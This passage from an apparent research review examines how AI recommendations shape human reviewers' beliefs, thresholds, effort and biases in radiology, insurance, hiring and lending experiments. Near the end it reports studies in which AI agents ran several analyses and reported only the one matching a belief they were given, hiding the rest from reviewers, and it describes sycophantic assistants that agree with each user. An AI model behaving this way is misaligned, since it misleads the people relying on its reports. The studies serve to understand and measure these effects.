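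To find out why, the researchers fitted a version of the odds rule with two weights:

final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)ᵇ × (radiologist's own odds)ᵈ.

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1 and use a likelihood ratio that allowed for the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and the radiologists ignored the overlap. With these weights, evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by only about 1.8. An officer who behaved the same way would go from 25% to about 40% in the first insurance example, where the right answer was 75%.

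Underweighting the AI can't explain why its predictions sometimes did harm. A person who adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up with a better estimate than if she hadn't adjusted it at all. The harm comes from the overlap. In the example with the reassuring scan, an officer who weighted the evidence as the radiologists did would raise her estimate from 50% to 57% when she should have lowered it to 25%. Underweighting the AI only makes this wrong adjustment smaller.

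The researchers checked this by sorting the readings by how the AI's prediction would move a radiologist who ignored the overlap. In 22.5% of readings, it would move her in the wrong direction, and the average error was 4.2 percentage points higher with the AI. In another 25.1%, it would move her in the right direction without going too far, and the error was 9.5 points lower. In the remaining 52.4%, it would move her in the right direction but too far, and the error was 3.2 points higher. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel out.

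The evidence for the experiment's main result is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not the model of how radiologists update. The size of b also depends on the model. It rises to 0.53 in a version where radiologists allow for the overlap, although that version fitted worse. The weights are also averages, and about 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

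People may underweight an AI's recommendation because they underestimate its accuracy or because they are overconfident in their own evidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that overconfidence was the main cause. If this holds elsewhere, telling reviewers how accurate the AI is may have little effect.

### Beliefs before and after a recommendation

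Many reviewers see only an AI's verdict, without the probabilities that the radiologists saw. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this situation with the 160 photographs from Caplin and colleagues. For each photograph, 377 people gave the probability that the person in it was over 21. They then saw an AI's message, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their answer. The study collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, each with one belief from before the recommendation and one from after.

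People were right about 61.8% of the photographs before the recommendation and 66.2% after it. The AI was right about 76.3%, so people gained less than a third of what they could have gained by copying it.

How far people moved depended on their first answer in a way that the odds rule doesn't predict. The AI said "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If this evidence is independent of the viewer's, it should move someone from 2.5% to about 7%, and someone from 45% to about 69%, so people who were unsure should move the most. Instead, people who started at 10% or below went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%, while those who started in the forties moved by only about 8 points. People hardly moved when the recommendation confirmed a belief that was already extreme.

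Some of this may be sensible, because people who say 2.5% are often overconfident and a contradiction gives them a reason to doubt their first look. But the results also fit a different account, in which people treat the message as a claim their estimate should agree with, rather than as evidence to weigh. If they already think the person is probably over 21, they have no need to change their estimate when the message says "More likely Over 21". If they don't, they move part of the way towards an estimate that agrees with it. A model built on this idea predicted people's answers better than the formula Agarwal and colleagues used.

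The published averages fit this account quite well. After an "over 21" message, people who started above about 62% did not change their answers. Those who started near 2.5% or in the forties moved roughly half the distance to 62%. After an "under 21" message, the threshold was 31%, and people moved about a third of the way there.

The researchers told half of the participants that the AI's overall accuracy was 76% and showed them its hit rates beside every recommendation. These participants changed their beliefs in almost the same way as those who were told nothing. Yet at the end, they guessed that the AI had been right 68.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% in the other group.

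### A lower threshold

In the experiments on radiologists and photographs, the researchers asked for probabilities, so they could see how beliefs changed. A decision also depends on the threshold, which is how probable something must seem before a person acts on it, and a recommendation could lower that threshold without changing the person's beliefs.

Researchers use signal detection theory to separate an officer's ability to tell bad claims from good ones from her general tendency to reject claims. The theory uses the share of bad claims that she rejects (the hit rate, H) and the share of good claims that she rejects (the false alarm rate, F). The function Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(80%) is 0.84.

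sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the officer tells bad claims from good ones. The criterion measures her threshold for rejecting a claim, and a lower number means she requires less evidence. Anna, the stricter officer, rejected 80% of bad claims and 10% of good ones. Ben rejected 50% and 1.7%. Their sensitivities are almost identical, at 2.12 and 2.13, but Anna's criterion is 0.22 and Ben's is 1.06.

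In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were included to mislead them. One group had no AI. Three groups saw recommendations from an AI that was 70% accurate. Of these, one saw only the recommendations, one also saw an explanation, and one also had tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had the tools but no recommendations.

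The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity. But people who saw only a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than people who had no AI. The criterion was 0.21 lower for those who also had the tools and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. People who had the tools without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as people with no AI.

A shift of 0.34 would matter to the insurer. If Ben's criterion fell by that much and his sensitivity stayed the same, he would catch about 63 of the 100 bad claims instead of 50, but wrongly reject about 33 good ones instead of 15. His accuracy would fall only from 93.5% to 93.0%. A deployer that looked only at accuracy would see almost no change, even though the number of patients with wrongly rejected claims had more than doubled.

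Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no more stable than other participants'. They were members of the public doing word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professionals. The lower criterion may also have a simpler explanation, which is that people partly followed an AI that recommended "present" too often. They would then answer "present" too often themselves, even if their own standard of evidence had not changed.

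People also use a threshold to decide whether they know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the last three experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

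| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments people chose whether to ask the AI, while in experiment 4 its answer appeared automatically, which made little difference. Without money at stake, people with the AI were right on 9.2% of the questions and people without it on 27.5%, so some people with the AI must have given up right answers that they had or could have reached. Having money at stake helped a little. In all three experiments that tested this, people with money at stake got more answers right than those without, and in the two where they could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked it less often. But they still declined to answer far less often than people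 without the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. Their confidence data point to another explanation. In experiment 2, people with the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for people without the AI. Under that payment rule, answering pays if the chance of being right is above 50%, so people who were 73.5% sure had good reason to answer at that level of confidence. Their mistake was to believe the AI, and they couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong.

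The experiments therefore show that people can adopt an AI's wrong answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", but they are weaker evidence that people's standards fell. Answering more often could be an improvement when the AI is usually right, but nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent in that case. An insurance officer's equivalent of "I don't know" is asking the clinic for more documents or passing the file to a colleague, and the insurer can easily count how often officers do either.

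### Less effort

A recommendation can also affect how much evidence people collect. Suppose reading a whole file lets an officer catch 80% of the software's errors. Reading 100 files then corrects eight errors if the software is right 90% of the time, but fewer than two if it is right 98% of the time. An officer with too many files has good reason to read less as the software improves, and she will then miss most of the errors that remain.

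In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Benk and Miller's participants decided fastest when they saw only a recommendation, taking 28.9 seconds on average. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, the median share of cancers radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This is close to the weak form of automation bias described earlier.

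People don't always put in less effort when they have a recommendation, though. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions, so their mistakes probably didn't come from rushing. But they were reading cases for a study, with no patients waiting.

### The cost of disagreeing

Reviewers may also follow a recommendation that they believe is wrong, because doing so is safer for them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant. Either decision can be a mistake, and a mistake is worse for her if she went against the algorithm's recommendation.

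Suppose that jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost of 1, and releasing someone who goes on to offend has a cost of 4. A judge who wants to minimise the expected cost should release a defendant if the risk of offending is at most

1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%.

Now the algorithm recommends jail. If she releases the defendant and he offends, she may face an inquiry or bad publicity, which adds 5 to the cost of that mistake. Her threshold falls to

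1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%.

If the algorithm had recommended release, jailing him unnecessarily might add 1 to the cost of that mistake, and her threshold would rise to

(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 4 + 1) = 33%.

After taking the algorithm's information into account, the judge puts a defendant's risk at 15%. She orders release if there is no formal recommendation and jail if the algorithm recommends it. She hasn't misjudged the risk, so a test of her beliefs would show no error, and training her to weigh evidence better wouldn't help.

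The model also applies to a doctor who orders an unnecessary test because she fears missing a diagnosis that the algorithm had flagged. The extra penalty can come from the decision-maker's own psychology rather than from an employer. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this can produce the same behaviour if people treat the recommended action as their starting point. In either case, the final decision reflects less of the information that the judge or doctor has and the algorithm lacks.

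This theory describes how people might behave, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Albright (2023), which isolated the effect of the recommendation on bail decisions and found that it changed how judges weighed risks. In an annotation experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, which suggests that even a little added effort matters. But child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County overruled wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so added effort doesn't always stop people from disagreeing with a recommendation.

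### Wrong suggestions in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an earlier study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, shows how large the combined effect can be. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists thought was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

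| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but only a little over half as often as they did with right suggestions. These figures don't show how the same radiologists would have done without any suggestions, so part of each gap between right and wrong suggestions could come from the right ones helping them.

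These results seem to contradict the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The mammogram readers saw a finished rating instead of a probability, and they had just watched the "AI" get ten cases in a row right. All three groups also disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so the same people were relying on it both too much and too little.

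Experts' greater resistance to wrong suggestions could also have several explanations. Someone who combines evidence correctly should adjust less toward a suggestion when her own evidence is stronger, so experts would be more resistant even if everyone reasoned well. Experts might also examine more of the image regardless of the suggestion, or have less to fear from disagreeing with it.

An older generation of computer aids, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms, led the most skilled readers to miss more cancers. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which the aid raised the share of cancers caught by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Among the six best readers, the share fell by 14.5 points. Good readers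 get more cases right on their own, so there are more correct answers that an aid can lead them to change. An average over all readers would have hidden most of the decline among the best ones.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

A deployer needs to know which mechanism is at work, because a fix for one may do nothing for another. To find out, an insurer could give officers a recommendation on a random half of their test claims and, for every claim, ask for a decision and the probability that the claim is bad. The table shows what the insurer should expect on the claims with recommendations if each mechanism acted alone.

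| Mechanism | Officers' stated probability | Decisions at the same stated probability | Time spent and documents opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation used as evidence | Moves towards the recommendation | No change | No change |
| Lower threshold | No change | More rejections, whatever the software recommends | No change |
| Less effort | Moves towards the recommendation, even when the file contradicts it | No change | Both fall |
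| Cost of disagreeing | No change | More rejections after "reject", more approvals after "approve" | No change |

Suppose that, among claims to which officers assign a probability of 40% to 50%, they reject 20% without a recommendation, 55% when the software recommends rejection and 5% when it recommends approval. Their beliefs are the same in all three cases, so the difference suggests that something deters them from disagreeing with the software. The insurer can check by letting a random half of the officers overrule the software without writing a justification. If these officers overrule it more often while their stated probabilities stay the same, having to write a justification was part of what deterred them. But if officers reject about 55% after either recommendation, their threshold for rejecting a claim has probably fallen.

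Reduced effort should be visible in the records of which pages officers opened. The insurer could also add wrong recommendations to closed claims, with the evidence against them on page 1 of some files and page 30 of others. Officers who have stopped reading whole files will catch the errors when the evidence is on page 1 but miss them when it is on page 30.

Neglect of overlapping evidence is harder to detect, because the insurer needs the officer's unaided probability, the software's estimate and the right answer for the same claims. A silent run followed by an independent review provides all three. Suppose officers working alone give a group of claims a 50% chance of being bad, the software estimates 25%, and the review finds that 25% are bad. If officers who see the software's estimate on similar claims answer 57%, they are treating it as separate evidence even though it overlaps with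 their own.

Auditors can't answer these questions from ordinary records. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have checked them less carefully, since the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the same period. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it is too crude a measure to show whether radiologists were right to accept flags they would earlier have rejected.

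One drawback of asking people for probabilities is that it may change their decisions. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who had neither AI help nor money at stake declined to answer 17% of the questions when they had to rate their confidence after each one, and between 32% and 44% when they didn't. The researchers suspect that the ratings encouraged people to guess. An insurer should therefore ask only some of its officers for probabilities, and check whether they decide in the same way as the rest.

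## What happens to people's existing biases when a recommendation arrives

Suppose a recruiter favours women without realising it, and her employer introduces software that recommends applicants for interview. Her bias might shrink, stay the same, grow, or be replaced by whatever bias the software has. All four outcomes have occurred in experiments.

### How two biases combine

Let a person's lean be the number of percentage points by which she favours women over equally qualified men. A simple model treats her final lean as a weighted average of her own lean and the machine's:

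final lean = (1 − w) × her lean + w × the machine's lean.

The weight w is 0 if she ignores the machine's recommendation and 1 if she copies it. Real people may not follow this formula, but it makes the possibilities easy to compare.

The recruiter's own lean is +6. The machine's lean is +10 for half the jobs, perhaps those in nursing, and −10 for the other half, perhaps those in engineering, so its average lean is zero. If she gives its recommendations a weight of 0.45 for every job, her final lean is +7.8 in nursing and −1.2 in engineering. The recommendations have therefore cut her average lean by almost half, from +6 to +3.3.

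If she instead gives the machine a weight of 0.7 when it leans her way and 0.2 when it leans the other way, her average weight is still 0.45, but her final lean is +8.8 in nursing and +2.8 in engineering, an average of +5.8. Almost all of her bias remains, although the machine is unbiased on average. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, her average lean would rise to +7.0, making her more biased with the machine than without it.

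Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs. If reviewers do this, an AI system can pass an audit of its average bias and still preserve or increase the reviewers' own biases.

### Why agreement doesn't prove selective adherence

People who favour women will agree more often with a machine when it recommends women, even if they give all its recommendations the same weight. Suppose a recruiter working alone picks the woman from 70% of evenly matched pairs of a man and a woman. Software then recommends the woman in half of the pairs and the man in the other half. The recruiter follows it 45% of the time, whatever it recommends, and otherwise decides as she would have done alone. Her rates of agreement are

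- when it recommends the woman: 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 83.5%
- when it recommends the man: 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 61.5%.

The 22-point difference comes entirely from her own preference, although it looks like selective adherence. Without the software, she would have picked the woman 70% of the time and the man 30%. Recommending the woman raised the first figure by 13.5 points out of a possible 30, and recommending the man raised the second by 31.5 out of a possible 70. Both are 45% of the possible increase. With the selective weights of 0.7 and 0.2, she would have agreed with the recommendations 91% and 44% of the time, and the increases would have been 70% and 20% of what was possible. Only a comparison with decisions made without recommendations can distinguish the two explanations.

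### The European Commission's experiment

The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission included this comparison. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The 1,411 HR and banking professionals then stated their preferences and chose between pairs of these applicants. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had done, or how much that applicant had repaid.

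One group of professionals had no AI. A second group had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. This AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A third group had a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. Both AIs graded each characteristic and gave an overall grade.

| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
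| No AI (460 people) | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI (474) | No clear lean | Lean not reduced |
| Generic AI (477) | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals relied equally on the two AIs, even though the researchers had warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

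Neither AI influenced individual choices much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

Personal preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups. Yet Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. Both findings can be true without selective adherence, because people who give every recommendation the same weight will still agree more often with an AI whose preferences match theirs.

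The equal influence of personal preferences doesn't rule out selective adherence either, because selective adherence can leave the gap between people almost unchanged. For example, two recruiters with leans of +6 and −6 are 12 points apart. If they receive recommendations from a machine that leans −10 and give them a constant weight of 0.45, they end at −1.2 and −7.8, and the gap shrinks to 6.6. With the selective weights, they end at +2.8 and −8.8, and the gap is 11.6.

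The fair AI's recommendations did not favor either gender, so giving them any weight should have reduced the influence of the professionals' own preferences. But that influence was not detectably smaller in the group with the fair AI. Together with the low rate of following, this suggests that the professionals gave both AIs little weight.

A small weight can still reverse a group's average lean if the machine's lean is large. For example, if people lean +3, the machine leans −50 and its weight is 0.1, the result is −2.3. But if the machine had no lean, the result would be +2.7, so a small weight doesn't explain why the preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. The researchers had told this group that relying on the AI would keep them from discriminating. This might have made people more careful about gender, but it's less clear why it wouldn't have made them more careful about nationality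 too.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer like this may recognise a biased recommendation and accept it anyway because she thinks the company wants her to.

### Leaving gender out of the model

In theory, leaving gender and nationality out of a model can make the final decisions less fair if a biased reviewer adjusts its recommendations to account for those traits.

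Suppose men repay loans 2 percentage points less often than women with otherwise identical files, but a loan officer believes the gap is 10 points. A model that uses gender gives a woman an 82% chance of repaying and a man with the same file 80%. The officer accepts both figures because she knows they already take gender into account.

The bank then removes gender from the model, which now gives both applicants an 81% chance of repaying. The officer knows that gender is missing, so she adjusts for it herself, raising the woman to 86% and lowering the man to 76%. Removing gender has eliminated the 2-point gap in the model's estimates but widened the gap in the officer's from 2 points to 10. If the bank lends to anyone with at least a 78% chance of repaying, the man gets a loan under the first model but not the second.

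The result depends on the officer. An officer who knew the true gap would reach 82% and 80% with either model, and one who copied the model would treat the applicants equally once gender was removed from it. An audit of the model alone would approve the change in all three cases.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite Khan (2023) for a related concern, that people who discriminate could start from an unbiased estimate and adjust it more precisely towards the applicants they prefer. If this had happened in their experiment, personal preferences should have mattered more with the fair AI than with the generic one, but they didn't. This is somewhat reassuring, although people who give an AI's grades little weight have little opportunity to use them this way.

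Peng and colleagues describe anti-discrimination law as forbidding models from using protected attributes such as gender for predictions, even to reduce bias, so the deployer may have to leave them out. The deployer can still test whether reviewers take those attributes into account when they decide.

### The University of Washington's hiring experiment

In the European experiment, the AI shifted people's choices but left their personal preferences in place. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that the AI came closer to replacing those preferences. They asked 528 people in the US to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), all similarly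 qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Each participant first chose without recommendations, then with recommendations from an even-handed AI, a moderately biased one and a severely biased one, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. They based the moderate level on how three real language models had ranked the candidates, and also tested the same amount of bias in the opposite direction. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white candidates, based on 1,526 scenarios.

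| AI's bias | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| None | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

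For low-status jobs, the difference between 41% without AI and 54% with an even-handed AI was not statistically significant. People's choices also didn't differ significantly from the AI's when its bias was moderate, but people resisted severe bias a little. For high-status jobs, an AI that recommended only white candidates raised their share of people's choices from 49% to 90%, or 41 of the possible 51 points. That is a weight of about 0.8 in the weighted average, far more than the European professionals seem to have given their AIs.

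The tasks may explain much of the difference. The candidates in the Washington experiment were about equally good, so people could follow a recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave professionals other reasons to prefer one. The European researchers also told people about the AI's bias, while Wilson and colleagues hid the purpose of their study. Most participants in the Washington experiment were not professional recruiters.

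A baseline study of these participants would have found no significant racial bias. An employer that relied on it would have expected fair decisions, but its staff would have favoured whichever group the software favoured.

Participants also took an implicit association test, which measured how readily they associated white people with high status. In an exploratory analysis, neither their scores nor their stated beliefs about race and status helped predict their choices. A deployer therefore has little reason to use these test scores to select reviewers who will resist biased recommendations.

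Taking the test may have affected people's choices, whatever their score. Half the participants took it before choosing candidates and half took it afterwards. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. For Asian candidates, the difference was in low-status jobs, where those who took the test first were about 13% less likely to favour them. Both differences went against the stereotype that links white people with high-status jobs.

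The evidence is weaker than the University of Washington's summary suggests when it describes this as a 13% drop in bias. The overall relationship between job status and task order was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The relationship also covered choices made without AI, so it doesn't establish that the test made people better at resisting biased recommendations. The test may simply have reminded them about race.

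People weren't always good judges of how much the AI influenced them. Those who called its recommendations unimportant still changed their choices by an average of 4 points when a severely biased AI followed the usual stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice familiar biases more easily. If so, training that covers only familiar stereotypes could leave reviewers unprepared for an AI with an unfamiliar bias.

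### When the pair is less biased than either member

A weighted average always lies between the two numbers it combines, but some results from the hiring experiment by Peng and colleagues fall outside that range. The table shows how many percentage points more often people or models correctly picked women than men. A negative number means they correctly picked men more often.

| Occupation and model | People alone | Model alone | Pair |
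|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals, word-count model | +9* | +23* | +15* |
| Surgeons, word-count model | −6 | −16* | −16* |
| Paralegals, neural network | +9* | +11* | +3 |
| Teachers, neural network | +10* | +3 | +2 |
| Physicians, neural network | −2 | +9* | 0 |

\* statistically significant

With the word-count model, the results fit the weighted average. For paralegals, the combined bias of person and model was +15, which implies a weight of 0.43 on the model. For surgeons, the combined bias was the same as the model's, which implies a weight of 1. In both cases, people were more biased with the model than alone.

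When people received the neural network's recommendations, their significant biases disappeared. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model being unbiased, but their figures show significant gender gaps in the network's picks of paralegals, physicians and surgeons. For paralegals, people and the network together had a gap of +3, which can't be a weighted average of their separate gaps, +9 and +11.

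Part of the explanation may be that people copied fewer of the network's mistakes. Across the six occupations, they followed between 50% and 66% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 70% to 81% of the word-count model's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find a word-count model easier to understand and so trust it more. Their suggestion is speculative, because participants saw only the recommendations and nobody told them what kind of model had produced them.

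Another possibility is that useful recommendations reduce guesswork. Someone who can't tell from a biography whether its subject is a paralegal may fall back on gender, but a recommendation may prompt them to reread the biography and find a better reason for their choice. However, the random recommendations, which contained no useful information, also reduced some biases. People favoured female teachers by 10 points when they decided alone, but by only 3 when they saw random recommendations. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each occupation had only 200 sets of biographies.

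A deployer that wants less biased decisions can't simply choose the model with the smallest gap on its own. For teachers, the word-count model and the neural network alone had nearly the same gap, 4 and 3 points in favour of women. When people made decisions with the models' recommendations, the gap was 7 points with the word-count model and 2 with the neural network, although neither gap was statistically significant.

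### Biases that people learn from a machine

The weighted average treats a person's own bias as fixed. If people learn from a machine's recommendations, their own bias can change too, and removing the machine may not reverse the change.

In the disease experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people in the UK diagnosed 60 fictitious patients with help from a balanced model and 60 with help from the lopsided model trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers told participants that colds were very common and dengue very rare. For each patient, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the model's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers chose cases so that each model's advice was right exactly half the time, so any difference between the models came from the kinds of mistakes they made rather than the number.

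The balanced model's advice multiplied the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 0.79, so people moved towards the more common disease. The lopsided model's effect was twice as large, and

0.79 × 2.00 = 1.58,

so its advice raised the odds by 58%. The bias also spread to people's first answers, before they saw the advice, while with the balanced model those answers moved away from dengue.

People learned this bias from a model whose advice they mostly rejected. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched 12% of the time with the lopsided model and 55% of the time with the balanced one. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the lopsided model, but they still diagnosed dengue more often.

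von Felten and colleagues describe this as the machine's bias compounding people's neglect of base rates. But their participants had little trouble with dengue at the start, when they correctly chose it less often than a cold. The experiment is better evidence that a machine can introduce a bias than that it can amplify one. The researchers also call these analyses exploratory, because they changed their method after registering the study.

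Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* describes three experiments, each with about 200 people, in which Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested how people make decisions after an AI stops giving them recommendations. Participants looked at images made of dots in two colours, which they believed were tissue samples, and decided whether each showed a fictional disease. More dots of one colour meant the disease was present. Some participants saw suggestions from a supposed AI, which were right when one colour clearly dominated but deliberately wrong when the numbers were close. The wrong suggestions were false positives for one group and false negatives for another.

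When the suggestions stopped, people kept making the same kind of mistake as their "AI". The task was easy for people who had never seen the suggestions. In one experiment, 80% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. Those who reported more trust in automation tended to copy its bias more.

The participants had never diagnosed this disease before, so they may have learned to label close cases "positive" because the AI did. An experienced doctor would have other knowledge to rely on. Joseph Kvedar, a dermatologist at Harvard, told Scientific American that the study has very limited implications for physicians, since it involved neither doctors nor approved software.

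Carry-over can also distort a joint test. Suppose officers have no bias before the test, but during it they lean 10 points against rural patients when they see recommendations and 4 points against them on the unaided cases in between. A deployer that compares aided with unaided cases will estimate that the recommendations add 6 points of bias, when they add 10. Assigning each officer to only aided or only unaided cases avoids this error.

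### Decisions with no right answer

Some decisions have no right answer against which to check the reviewer's. For example, how generous a charity should be with an applicant depends partly on its values. The deployer can't count errors in these decisions, but it can measure whether recommendations shift reviewers' decisions in one direction or push them further apart.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures how much people's decisions differ according to their initial leanings. In each of its 30 tasks, participants said which way they were leaning before they decided. In one task, for instance, they had to decide how much money to send to someone else, and first said whether they were leaning towards a little or a lot. Among people who had no AI, those leaning towards the higher choice chose more on average than those leaning towards the lower one in every task, and the difference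 was statistically significant in 29 of them. The study calls this difference "polarization".

Suppose half of users lean towards generosity and give £50 on average, while the other half give £20. An assistant that encourages everyone to give more might move these averages to £60 and £30, which raises the overall average by £10 but leaves the £30 gap unchanged. A sycophantic assistant, which agrees with whoever is using it, might move them to £60 and £10. The overall average would stay at £35, but the gap would grow to £50. A deployer that looked only at the overall average would conclude that the sycophantic assistant had no effect.

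Research also involves choices between defensible options. To estimate whether an exposure causes a disease, an analyst has to decide which other factors to hold constant. If the exposure leads people to take more medication, and the medication affects their risk, comparing only people with the same medication use removes part of the exposure's total effect. This is a mistake when estimating the total effect, but may be reasonable when estimating the effect that doesn't pass through medication.

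An AI system that does the analysis can choose methods that favor the result it expected. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different beliefs about the answer and recorded every analysis they ran. After trying several analyses, the agents tended to report one whose result matched the belief they had been given. Many of the reports passed a review of their methods because the reviewers saw only a defensible analysis, not the ones the agent had discarded.

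Clear instructions can reduce this problem. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent's results depended on whether the harmful exposure in the data was presented as a vaccine. The difference shrank when the researchers asked specifically for the total effect, and again when they added that follow-up visits and medication use came after the exposure.

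Both studies are about how AI agents reach their conclusions, so they can't show how often human analysts accept those conclusions. But they show why a reviewer could have trouble noticing the bias. Someone who approves such a report may not even meet Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias, because the report contains no evidence against its conclusion.

A deployer could measure how much recommendations influence human analysts by choosing a question with two defensible methods, A and B, and recommending one of them at random. If the recommendations have no influence, analysts will follow them about half the time, whichever method they prefer. For example, if 70% of analysts prefer A, they will follow 70% of the recommendations for A and 30% of those for B, which averages 50%. A rate of 80% would mean that the recommendations had considerable influence, even though no analyst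 had made a mistake.

A recommendation's influence matters most when many analysts use the same assistant. If 50 analysts would split evenly between A and B on their own, but 45 choose A when the assistant recommends it, a reader may mistake their agreement for independent support for A.

### How to find out when each pattern occurs

The existing experiments differ in too many ways to show why recommendations replaced people's biases in one and left them largely in place in another. To find out, researchers could first use a set of matched files to measure how much each reviewer favours men or women. For each new file, they would randomly show her no recommendation, one that favours the woman or one that favours the man. They could then estimate separately how much weight she gives to recommendations that match her bias and to those that don't.

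Strong selective adherence would be easy to detect. In the earlier example, the recruiter agreed with 61.5% of recommendations to choose the man if her weights were constant and 44% if they were selective. By the formula used for the insurer's test, distinguishing these rates takes about 125 independent decisions at each rate. A smaller difference, such as 61.5% versus 57%, would take almost 1,900 at each rate.

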